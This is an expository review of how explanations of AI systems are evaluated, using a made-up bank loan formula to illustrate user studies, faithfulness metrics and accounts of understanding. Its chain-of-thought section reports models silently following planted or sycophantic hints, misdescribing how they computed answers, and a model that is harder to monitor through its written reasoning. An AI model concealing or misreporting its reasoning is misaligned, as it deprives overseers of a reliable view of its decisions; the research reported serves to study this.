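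An officer who has the four contributions from the loan formula can add them up and predict the model's decision every time. The explanation therefore gets a perfect score for simulatability, but that score doesn't measure whether the officer would notice that the debt figure contradicts the bank statements.

Liao and colleagues suggest choosing a simplified task that matches what the explanation is for. If users need to know when to overrule a model, researchers could test whether users can tell from the explanation that a prediction is uncertain. This test seems more promising than a prediction task, though researchers would still have to check it against real decisions.

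Opinions are a problem partly because people respond to an explanation's form as well as its content. A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used such explanations in an experiment on learning chess.

Online participants practised two tactics, forks and pins, on up to ten puzzles. After a wrong move, the program recommended a better one. One group got only the recommendation. The placebic group also got a sentence such as "This move is the most advantageous", while a third group got an "actionable" explanation such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried five test puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle was

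score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

so that people did better by making fewer moves and taking less time.

| Group | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

A test score of 0.129 corresponds to solving a two-move puzzle in about 30 seconds, and 0.102 to about 48 seconds. The difference between the actionable and placebic groups was statistically significant. In the final survey, however, the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the program, or in how well they thought the program explained its moves. The survey alone would therefore not have revealed the difference in learning, and ranking the explanations only by practice scores would have put the empty ones first.

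People given placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfied than people given none, so the experiment did not support the broader claim in the paper's abstract that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of their quality. With about 30 people per group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the groups were equally satisfied. The group given actionable explanations also did not do significantly better on the test than the group given none.

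Shymanski and colleagues removed unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts, which reduced the test data from 371 attempts by 97 people to 208 attempts by 70 people. If the type of explanation affected who gave up, removing these attempts could have distorted the comparison. The screen also blurred for a moment whenever an explanation appeared, so the groups with explanations had more interruptions, which could also have affected the results.

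### The controls a study needs

To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers need a comparison group that differs from the explanation group in only one respect. The bank could use up to four such groups.

| Comparison group | What officers see with the documents | What a better result with the explanation would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The inputs only | The score and explanation together help |
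| Advice only | The inputs, score and threshold | Adding an explanation helps |
| Placebic | The same, plus a sentence that adds nothing | The content of the explanation helps |
| Simpler tool | The same as advice only, plus a list of mismatches between inputs and documents | The explanation beats a cheaper alternative |

A suitable placebic sentence would be "The system calculated this score from the applicant's income, debt, years in job and postcode risk." It is true and sounds relevant, but the officers can already see those four inputs. It should appear in the same place as the real explanation and take about as long to read.

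The original plan had the advice-only and simpler-tool groups. Adding a placebic group of 63 would raise the number of officers from 189 to 252. This is probably worth the money if the bank intends to claim that the contributions themselves help. The bank can leave out the unaided group because it is not testing whether the score is useful.

Researchers often confuse the first two comparisons. If unaided people do worse than people who get both advice and an explanation, the advice alone might account for the difference. Measuring the same officers before and after they receive explanations is also not enough, since they may improve with practice.

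### Language models as stand-ins for participants

A language model can read a thousand files overnight, which is faster than recruiting 252 loan officers. Kenny and colleagues adapted five published studies, one for each purpose, and gave them to 14 models that can read text and images. The models included several versions of GPT and Claude, and five with downloadable weights.

Kenny and colleagues expected the models to rank the explanations in the same order as people did, but not to match people's scores. They compare this to two badly adjusted thermometers, which can both still show which room is warmer. A model is sure to rank two explanations in the same order as people if its errors on them differ by less than the average human scores do.

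The blood-alcohol averages illustrate this. If a model scored 20 points higher than people with both kinds of explanation, it would get 83.6% with counterfactual explanations and 81.4% with causal ones, the same order as people's scores. If it scored 20 points higher with counterfactual explanations but 23 points higher with causal ones, it would get 83.6% and 84.4%, reversing the order. A researcher with a new explanation method doesn't know the human averages, so they can't check this condition without testing people.

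The table gives the average agreement across the 14 models, measured by Spearman's ρ. This is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Purpose and study | What worked best with people | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement: film recommendations | Showing how similar users rated the film | 0.76 |
| Knowledge extraction: blood alcohol | Counterfactual explanations | 0.71 |
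| Reliance calibration: predicting income | Showing similar past cases | 0.67 |
| Model improvement: predicting diabetes | Combining information about the data and the model | 0.57 |
| Actionable recommendation: loan refusals | Plans that required smaller changes | 0.51 |

The 14 models averaged 0.65 overall. GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B lowest, at 0.31. Newer and larger models were not reliably better, since Claude 4.8 Opus scored 0.61 and the much older GPT-4o mini scored 0.63.

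These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Three of the studies ranked only three conditions, and a random ranking of three has an even chance of producing a ρ of 0.5 or more, so a 0.5 from a single model is weak evidence. Together, the models did much better than chance. In the knowledge study, for example, eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, while random guessing would produce about two exact matches. But the models probably learned from much of the same text, so their results are not independent.

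In the loan study, Kenny and colleagues did not have human ratings of the same plans, so they instead checked whether the models' stated willingness to follow a plan fell as the required changes grew, as people's had in the original study. The ρ of 0.51 therefore shows that the models had the same general tendency, not that their responses matched people's for particular plans.

### Where the rankings failed

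Across 26 pairs of conditions, more models got the order right when the gap between the human averages was larger (ρ = 0.54). This limits the models' usefulness, because researchers most need help with close comparisons.

Model improvement was particularly difficult. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals used an interactive dashboard to improve a model that predicts diabetes. The language models had five attempts at a similar task, using written information and, in some conditions, an image of the data. Two Claude models ranked the conditions in nearly the reverse order (ρ = −0.5). Of the 420 fourth attempts that Kenny and colleagues examined, only 40 set a new best score, and 19 of those did so by a single case out of 116.

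The test failed for a different reason when the models had to work out people's professions from short biographies. The models did so well without help that explanations could hardly improve their results. Kenny and colleagues moved this task to an appendix and based the reliance figure on the income task alone. They also dropped one of two measures from the loan study after the fact. They disclose and explain both decisions, but the averages in the table would be more convincing if they had fixed the analysis in advance.

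Their reliance task also lacked an advice-only group. The control condition had neither advice nor an explanation, so the result can't separate the two.

I expect the biography problem to recur with the bank's files. A language model doesn't get tired or run out of time after three minutes, so it might check every input against every document and catch all ten mistakes in every group. Telling it to imagine being a busy loan officer may not prevent this.

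Taking more samples doesn't solve these problems. With 100 samples, a model reproduced about 93% of the pairwise comparisons in its own full results, and with 300, about 97%. These figures measure only how consistent the model is with itself, and it could still be wrong about people.

### Asking a model to rate explanations

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had a language model judge explanations rather than use them. GPT-5.4 played four roles, from machine-learning developer to end user, and rated explanations from one to seven on qualities such as clarity, faithfulness and actionability. This produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings.

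To validate the method, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked 48 people to rate some of the same explanations. The main comparison covered four text explanations and eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings with a correlation (ρ) of 0.693. This calculation pools very different qualities, so the correlation will be high if people and the model both rate most explanations as clear and few as actionable, even if they disagree about which explanation is best.

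There is some sign of such disagreement. For actionability, ρ was −0.894, so the model nearly reversed the human order. Each of these separate figures depends on only four explanations and could easily change with more, as Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge.

The model's faithfulness ratings also barely correlated (ρ = −0.127) with an automated test that removes the most important inputs and measures how much the prediction changes. They agreed much better with measures of how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly. This may be partly because the model gave higher ratings to SHAP, which was also the more stable of the two methods compared.

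Even a model that agreed perfectly with human ratings would have the problem seen in the chess experiment, where people's ratings did not show which explanations had taught them anything. Kenny and colleagues' approach is better in this respect for purposes that require the model to perform a task, but for engagement and loan advice they also relied on ratings.

### Could the models have read the answers?

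The five human studies were public before Kenny and colleagues ran their tests, so the models' training data may have included the results. A model that had memorized the finding that counterfactual explanations did best would not be predicting how people behave.

In the blood-alcohol study, Kenny and colleagues replaced the well-known Widmark equation with an invented rule and gave the inputs names such as X1 and X2, so that a model could not answer the questions by recalling the equation. They also argue that memorised answers should raise a model's score equally with every explanation, leaving the ranking of the explanations unchanged, unless the scores are already close to perfect.

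They regard memorisation as a serious concern only when models must make predictions, but I think it could matter at least as much for ratings. Memorising which explanation did best doesn't directly help a model apply an invented rule, but it could directly influence how highly the model rates a film recommendation. The film study dates from 2000, so people have had plenty of time to write about it.

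Kenny and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o remembered that study. They asked it 30 times for the published rating of each explanation, and its answers correlated only weakly with the real ratings (r = 0.208). This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only one older model. As they point out, failing to recall a result on request doesn't prove that the result was absent from the training data or had no influence.

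A better test would record the models' rankings before a new study with people. The bank could do this cheaply with its 252 officers. If several models predicted the right order, the bank could use them to choose which explanation formats to test next. Kenny and colleagues likewise recommend using the models to supplement human studies, not replace them.

### Designs that other researchers can reuse

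Much of the work of a human study goes into designing it. In spring 2025, 20 researchers met at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to develop experiments that others could adapt. Stumpf, Teso and Daly outline three experiments in *Explainability in Focus*, none of which the group had yet carried out.

The first is about improving a model that sorts medical images into five types of tumour. Experts review 20 images, about three of which the model has labelled wrongly, and correct its mistakes. One group gets no explanations, and each of the others gets a different kind. The researchers then retrain the model with the corrections and test it on new images. They keep the number of mistakes low so that experts don't lose trust in the model, but this makes the test coarse. Each expert can catch only zero to three mistakes, and correcting three labels may hardly change the retrained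 model.

In the second design, nurses decide which of ten patients should get the only free bed in intensive care. They choose alone, see the AI system's ranking, and then choose again. Some see only the ranking, while others also see a counterfactual explanation or feature attributions. The system is right 80% of the time, and the researchers report results separately for cases where it is right and wrong. This is the most useful of the three designs because it allows comparisons with each nurse's unaided choice and with nurses who saw only the ranking. Adding a placebic group and a simpler-tool group would provide the remaining comparisons.

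The third concerns fairness in an AI system that screens job applicants. Participants take the role of an applicant, hiring manager, job-centre worker or watchdog and look at one of six versions of the interface. They then answer questions about how fair the system seems, how satisfied they are and what they understood. Stumpf and colleagues don't specify whether the system is fair, so nobody could tell which participants judged it correctly. Researchers could fix this by adding a known bias to the system that half of the participants see.

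### A five-point checklist

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for papers on explainability. The last column applies it to the loan-officer study, with the placebic group added.

| Point | Typical failure | The loan-officer study |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | The goal is circular or undefined | Officers should send back refusals that a wrong input decided |
| Falsifiable claims | No result could count against the claim | The claim fails if officers catch no more mistakes with the contributions than with the placebic sentence |
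| Faithfulness | A picture of the explanation serves as the evidence | Each contribution must equal weight times value |
| Application | The paper says only that the method "helps trust" | Officers review refusals to correct errors |
| Evaluation in context | The paper uses only automatic measures | Working officers take part, but with prepared files and outside their branches |

The study meets the first four points but only partly meets the fifth. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that there may be no single paper that meets all five.

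The fifth point would be too strict for a new method that nobody is ready to try on loan officers. Doshi-Velez and Kim sensibly argue that the test should match the claim. Under this rule, researchers can publish evidence that the method describes a model accurately, as long as they don't also claim that it helps loan officers find mistakes.

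## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Neither faithfulness nor plausibility guarantees the other. If the bank's letter gave the applicant's income as the reason for the refusal, many people would believe it, because lenders often turn people down for earning too little. The explanation would still be unfaithful, because income added a point to this applicant's score.

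People usually can't detect unfaithfulness by reading an explanation. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a neural network had recognised animals in photographs. Each explanation highlighted part of the picture. Some choices correlated strongly with the features people expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. People would probably have favoured an explanation that highlighted the stripes even if the network had relied on the grass behind the tiger.

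### Removing an input

The most common test is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks as important and measure how much the output changes. The bank's formula needs a number for every input, so the tester "removes" debt by replacing it with a neutral value and leaving the rest of the application unchanged. The tester recalculates the score, then does the same with an input that the explanation ranks lower. If the explanation is faithful, replacing debt should change the score more.

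| Input replaced | Neutral value | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −2.5 | Refused |
| Debt | 0 | 0.5 | Approved |
| Postcode risk | 0 | −1.5 | Refused |
| Debt | 0.5 | −1 | Refused |

With 0 as the neutral value, removing debt raises the score by 3 and reverses the refusal. Removing postcode risk raises it by only 1, and the refusal stands. A letter stating that debt decided the outcome would pass this test.

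Zero is the average across all applicants. Suppose this applicant is in their twenties and the average debt for that age group is 0.5. If the bank treats 0.5 as neutral, removing debt raises the score only to −1, and the same letter fails. With a neutral value above 2/3, debt would appear to matter less than postcode risk. Only the neutral value changes between these cases, and the word "faithful" doesn't specify which one to use.

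The purpose of a refusal letter can help to settle which applicant to use for comparison. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons in refusal letters by comparing the refused applicant with an approved one. In their example, the approved applicant is at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. If the invented bank's inputs followed a normal curve, that person would have an income of about 0.67, so the refused applicant's above-average income of 0.5 would count against them. Shanklin and colleagues think a comparison with someone close to the approval threshold is easier to justify, because the letter should show where the application fell short of approval.

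### Retraining, scrambled weights and known rules

Removing inputs can also produce cases unlike anything in the training data. If a tester greys out patches of a photograph, the network's output may change because those patches mattered or because the network was never trained on photographs with grey patches.

A procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain) deals with this. Researchers remove the top-ranked inputs from every training example, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy drops. Because the new model is trained on examples with grey holes, the holes no longer distort its predictions. However, the test no longer examines the original model. If the bank retrained its formula without postcode risk, and income closely tracked postcode, the new formula might predict repayment just as well. The tester could then conclude that postcode was unimportant, although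 the original formula subtracted a point from this applicant's score because of postcode risk.

Another test replaces the model's weights with random ones and runs the explanation method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on anything the model learned. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that explanations of image models often resemble the output of a simple edge-detection filter. An outline of a tiger looks like a reasonable explanation of the label "tiger", but an edge detector would draw the same outline for a network with random weights. Passing this test proves little, because even a method that reversed the sign of every contribution would give different explanations after the weights changed.

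The most direct check is to test the explanation on a model whose true rule is known. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets so that they knew which features an explanation should identify. One way is to give photographs random labels and then add a small mark to every photograph with a particular label. A model that predicts the label well must be using the mark, because nothing else in the photograph helps predict the label. Zhou and colleagues tested three common types of explanation this way and found several deficiencies.

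Stefanowski reports similar results from an experiment by Riccardo Guidotti. Methods that explained a model with rules missed some of the true conditions as the number of features grew, while feature-importance methods missed relevant features and gave others the wrong weight. These failures are serious because the task was easier than usual. Success would be less informative, because the fact that SHAP recovers the bank's four contributions exactly doesn't show it would be right about a network with ten million parameters.

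### Why the tests disagree

Explanation methods often give conflicting accounts of the same output, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called the "disagreement problem". Faithfulness metrics also conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes work by Richard Tomsett and colleagues in which one metric often ranked a method first and another ranked it last. It recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

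Shanklin and colleagues wanted to know why this happens. They proved that three popular tests can contradict one another, using an invented model with four inputs that are either on or off. The model's score is 20 when all four are on. They compared three explanations of that score:

| Explanation | Contributions of inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
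|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

To measure infidelity, the tester switches off one input at a time, compares the fall in the model's score with the input's contribution according to the explanation, and averages the squared differences. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the explanation's top two inputs stay on, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those two are switched off.

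Each test ranks a different explanation first. A has a perfect infidelity score but comes last on the other two tests. This happens because inputs 3 and 4 can substitute for each other. Switching off input 3 alone lowers the model's score by 2 and input 4 alone by 1, but switching off both lowers it by 19. A test that changes one input at a time can't detect this substitution.

The bank's formula adds its terms, so no input can substitute for another. If all three tests used the same neutral values, the true contributions would get the best possible result on each. The conflict arises with more complicated models, which most need explaining.

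Shanklin and colleagues then rewrote eight published tests in a common form and found that they differ in which altered inputs they use, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. A list of input contributions can be read as a prediction of what happens when each input changes, a ranking of the inputs, or a selection of the few that matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies which of these the explanation should provide. On this view, a more precise test would not remove the disagreement.

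This is persuasive for the tests they cover, but their common form includes only tests that judge a fixed model by its outputs, so it is unsurprising that all eight share that standard. The form excludes ROAR, and would also exclude a requirement that an explanation match the model's internal computation.

One of their examples shows how the choice could affect a refusal letter. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to a model's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure uses a method related to SHAP, which would assign 2 to each of the first two factors. A letter with room for two reasons would therefore list missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the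 listed ones. If the credit-use figure were a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If a short history and heavy credit use were each enough to trigger the full penalty, an applicant with both would still get the full penalty after fixing only one, so the letter would mention neither.

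### Correct about the model or correct about the world

Haufe and colleagues think researchers design a method first and look for uses afterwards, without ever defining what makes an explanation correct. They want researchers to find out what people need to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method to solve it.

As a start, they propose the formal condition that a method should give importance to an input only if that input is statistically associated with the outcome the model is meant to predict. They consider this condition necessary, but not sufficient, for many common uses of explanations. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations can all violate it.

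The bank's formula could show how. Suppose that lenders in high-risk areas keep poor records, so an applicant's recorded debt is too low by 2/3 of a unit for each unit of postcode risk. Suppose also that the area itself has no connection with repayment. A model that wanted to subtract 3 points per unit of true debt would have to correct the records:

−3 × (recorded debt + 2/3 × postcode risk) = −3 × recorded debt − 2 × postcode risk

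These are exactly the bank's weights. Postcode risk would have a weight of −2 even though people in high-risk areas were just as likely to repay as anyone else. Haufe and colleagues call an input like this a suppressor, because it improves predictions by cancelling out errors in another input. In their medical example, a disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but a model may still need age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual.

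Removal tests don't reveal the problem. Removing postcode risk would make the formula predict repayment less accurately, so a method that named postcode risk as important would appear faithful. Haufe and colleagues object that someone could then wrongly conclude that postcode risk predicts default.

But the method would be right about the formula, which did take a point off the applicant's score for postcode risk. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that the right attribution depends on what someone wants to know. They compared two versions of the calculation behind SHAP, both of which fill in the inputs that haven't been revealed yet. The "true to the model" version ignores the inputs already revealed when it does this, while the "true to the data" version uses values that usually accompany them. The second version can give credit to an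 input that the model never uses. For example, when a model of mortality included waist size but not body mass index, this version gave importance to body mass index because the two are correlated.

Each version did better at a different job. For the first job, Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model on real loans and replaced up to ten of each applicant's inputs with the average, starting with those ranked most important. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the "true to the model" ranking. This is fairly predictable, because they measured success by the model's own prediction. For the second job, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the "true to the data" ranking found more of the 40.

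Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several kinds of correctness, so the two sides are closer than they appear. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) takes a similar position, comparing explanations to statistics, which are useful only when people know how the numbers relate to their questions about the world.

The proposed condition also has a gap. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that inputs can be informative together when neither is informative alone. Suppose, for example, that a staircase light has a switch at each end, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. You can work out whether the light is on from the positions of both switches, but knowing only one doesn't help you predict it. A rule that scored each input separately would therefore give neither switch any importance.

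Suppressors aren't necessarily a fault in the model either. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses image models that use a watermark to filter out irrelevant variation, and warns that "correcting" them could make them less accurate.

The refusal letter should use an explanation that is faithful to the bank's formula. If the bank wants to defend the postcode rating as a predictor of default, it will also need repayment records.

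### A language model's written reasoning

A chain of thought is prose, so researchers can't test it in quite the same way as a list of contributions. One common approach is to count how often the reasoning mentions a planted hint, as in the experiment described earlier, but the result depends heavily on who or what counts the mentions.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using five kinds of hint that pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young then used three methods to decide whether the reasoning had acknowledged the hint.

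| Method | Share judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same search, with three language models voting on the remaining cases | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The gap was largest for sycophancy hints, such as a professor's suggested answer. The combined search and vote classified 97.3% of these cases as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified 53.9% as faithful. A model might write that a professor suggests B and that it will work out the answer independently, then choose B anyway. A phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement of the hint, but a stricter judge might not.

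The models' ranking also depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the search and vote, at 98.9%, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8%, respectively. Both scores are far above its 39% in the 2025 experiment mentioned earlier, although that experiment used different prompts and a different version of the model. Young doesn't claim that any of the three methods is correct, but the results show that a single percentage means little unless researchers also report how they judged the answers.

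Researchers can also adapt the removal test by hiding the written reasoning from the model and measuring how much its answers change. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tried this on two models, one of which had been labeled more faithful based on what it put into words. Hiding the reasoning should have changed that model's answers more, but it changed them less. The model may have reported its reasons accurately but been able to reach the answer without writing them down. The labels may also have been wrong, since such judgments varied so much in Young's study.

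Mayne, Kang and colleagues took a more optimistic approach. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), they argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure was

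gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has removed a third of the errors, a gain of 33%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by another model that had given the same answer helped less, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own behaviour that other models lack. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

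Some explanations were badly wrong. For 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

This is good evidence that models' explanations contain information about their behaviour, at least for short questions with a few clearly stated facts. It is weaker evidence that the explanations describe how the models reach their answers. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school. It had used a different method, but its explanation would still help someone predict its answers to other sums.

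Tests of written explanations may also disagree about individual cases. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail measures of faithfulness to four models' explanations of answers to common-sense questions. On average, the measures disagreed 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models change. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models and could complete many more tasks without one. Even a faithful chain of thought would be of limited use if the model did most of its reasoning outside it.

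### From faithful to useful

Moshkovitz and colleagues regard faithfulness as usually necessary but not sufficient, because a correct explanation can be too coarse to be informative. For example, an applicant who is correctly told "debt lowered your score by 3" still doesn't know how much debt to pay off.

Suppose a second bank uses the same formula, except that it takes off 3 points for any debt of 0.9 or more and nothing for a smaller debt. Measured against a person whose inputs are all average, the applicant's four contributions are the same at both banks. But to get the loan, they have to cut their debt from 1 to 1/6 at the first bank and only to just below 0.9 at the second. Both lists of contributions are faithful, but the applicant can't tell from either one how far to cut their debt.

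*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general version of this point. It covers methods with two properties that SHAP also has: the contributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate contributions. It shows that users of such methods can't in general do better than random guessing when they try to work out how to change a decision or whether a model relies on a misleading feature. But an applicant who knew that the first bank's formula was a simple weighted sum could easily work out the answer.

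If its contributions pass the tests, the bank can say that they describe its formula correctly relative to a stated neutral value, but not that they will help anyone. Information can also be useful without describing the model. A leaflet telling every refused applicant to check the bank's record of their debts wouldn't describe the formula, but could lead someone to discover that the bank had mixed up two customers' files.

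## Testing whether people understand the system

An applicant who reads a faithful refusal letter can usually repeat that debt took 3 points off the score. Establishing whether they understand the refusal is harder, partly because philosophers disagree about what understanding is, though most agree that it takes more than having heard the right facts.

### Knowing, feeling and understanding

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming but can't say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures, so they don't understand why. Similarly, an applicant who can only repeat the refusal letter knows that debt led to the refusal, but not whether paying off half the debt would have helped.

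Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reports wide agreement that understanding comes in degrees and can't be reduced to an "aha!" feeling. On Fleisher's own account, people understand something if they accept an explanation that describes the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) quotes a similar view from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, that to understand something is to have a working model of it in your mind.

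Páez argues that nobody can understand a single decision without understanding something about the model that made it. To work out whether a smaller debt would have changed the decision, the applicant needs to know roughly how much debt affects the result and where the threshold for approval is. He is sceptical of tools that let people change the inputs and watch the output, because users learn only loose generalisations from a few trials. His scepticism seems too strict for this case. An applicant who moves a slider on the bank's website until the refusal becomes an approval has found out how much debt to pay off, even if they can't say why that amount is enough.

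### Six abilities and how to test them

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose that researchers treat understanding as a set of abilities, which makes it possible to test. They found that several disciplines already treat it this way. The philosopher Alison Hills, for example, counts the abilities to follow an explanation, put it in one's own words and draw conclusions about similar cases as part of understanding.

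Speith and colleagues sort the abilities into six groups. The table splits prediction in two and gives each ability a possible test question about the loan. Questions for real applicants would need to be in pounds and years.

| Ability | Question for the refused applicant | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what information means | What does "postcode risk: −1" mean? | The rating of my area took a point off my score |
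| Assessing whether something is wrong | Another letter states that an above-average income lowered the score. Could that be right? | No, a higher income always raises the score |
| Predicting an output | Would the bank approve someone with an income of 1, debt of 0.5, average time in their job and postcode risk of 0.5? | No: 2 − 1.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Would you have got the loan with a value of 2 for years in job? | No, the score would have been −1 |
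| Intervening to get a chosen result | Your income rises to 1. How far must you cut your debt? | To 0.5: 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Explaining | Tell a friend how the bank decided | The friend can then answer the questions above |
| Designing | Write a rule that makes the same decisions | The formula, or an equivalent |

Speith and colleagues know of no study that tests designing, which is usually too hard. Training a neural network wouldn't count, because the person who trains it doesn't specify how it works.

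They arrange the six groups in a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top, but the order is loose. Someone might be able to explain how a score was produced but know too little about lending to judge whether it was reasonable. Not everyone needs the abilities near the top. An applicant who wants to find out whether a decision was unfair has to assess it. An auditor also has to predict whether the system will keep meeting the chosen standard, and a developer who repairs the system has to intervene. In Langer and colleagues' model, understanding links information to a satisfied goal. A researcher can use the six groups to specify which kind of understanding a particular goal requires.

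Krishnan objects that such abilities are more plausibly a result of interpretability than interpretability itself. A person might understand a refusal perfectly but be unable to put it into words, while someone else might parrot an explanation or guess correctly without understanding it. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting and guessing don't count as explaining and predicting. Researchers can catch both by asking people to reword the explanation and predict the outcomes of a range of changed cases.

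This is probably good enough for the bank, because an applicant would be no better off understanding the refusal in a way that didn't change what they could do. It doesn't settle what understanding is, and Speith and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### Whether a false explanation can help

An explanation can leave things out, or even get them wrong, and still help people answer questions like these. Some critics argue that post-hoc explanations give people only a false sense of understanding, because the simple stand-in model works differently from the original and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher accepts that the models differ in these ways but denies that this prevents understanding, since many successful scientific models have the same defects.

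The ideal gas law assumes that gas molecules never interact. Real molecules do, but this hardly affects the result at low pressure and high temperature. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. Fleisher thinks idealisations help partly by making a model simple enough to grasp, and partly by showing what makes no difference, as the gas law does by setting the interactions to zero. They can also leave out factors that do matter to make a single pattern clearer. For example, one model of why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours falsely assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. This makes it easy to see that sharing benefits a bat in the long run if others return the favour.

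According to Fleisher, LIME, which fits a simple approximation around one case, has all three benefits. Researchers applied it to a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies and found that the classifier was relying on snow in the background. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to calling such approximations explanations, but they accept that the approximations can help trained professionals learn to predict a system's decisions and how it might fail.

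Distortions can also mislead. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computing time, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. As a result, the model overestimated farms' share of the pollution.

Sullivan applies a theory of idealisation in which a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. One way to test whether an explanation meets this condition is to remove the inputs it treats as irrelevant, in every possible combination, and check that the decision never changes. This test resembles the sufficiency measure described earlier, but it is based on the decision rather than the size of the score.

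Suppose the bank sends both refused applicants a letter that mentions only debt. For the applicant with a debt of 1, the letter passes because the score stays below 0 whichever other input the bank sets to the average, so the simplification is harmless. For the applicant with a debt of 0.5, setting postcode risk to the average raises the score from −1 to 0, and the bank approves the loan. Leaving postcode risk out of this applicant's letter is therefore deceptive.

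Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods are all at risk of failing as idealisations. She notes that the gas law works largely because its users know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate. Most loan applicants don't know the bank's model that well. Páez, who defends simplified models, likewise wants them to be as faithful as possible and their limits to be fully disclosed.

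Fleisher is more optimistic, but about what these methods could do in principle. He admits that successful uses may be rare now, since different methods often contradict each other. He also holds that a reason given to justify a refusal must have actually driven the decision, so his argument doesn't support a refusal letter that cites income when income added a point to the applicant's score.

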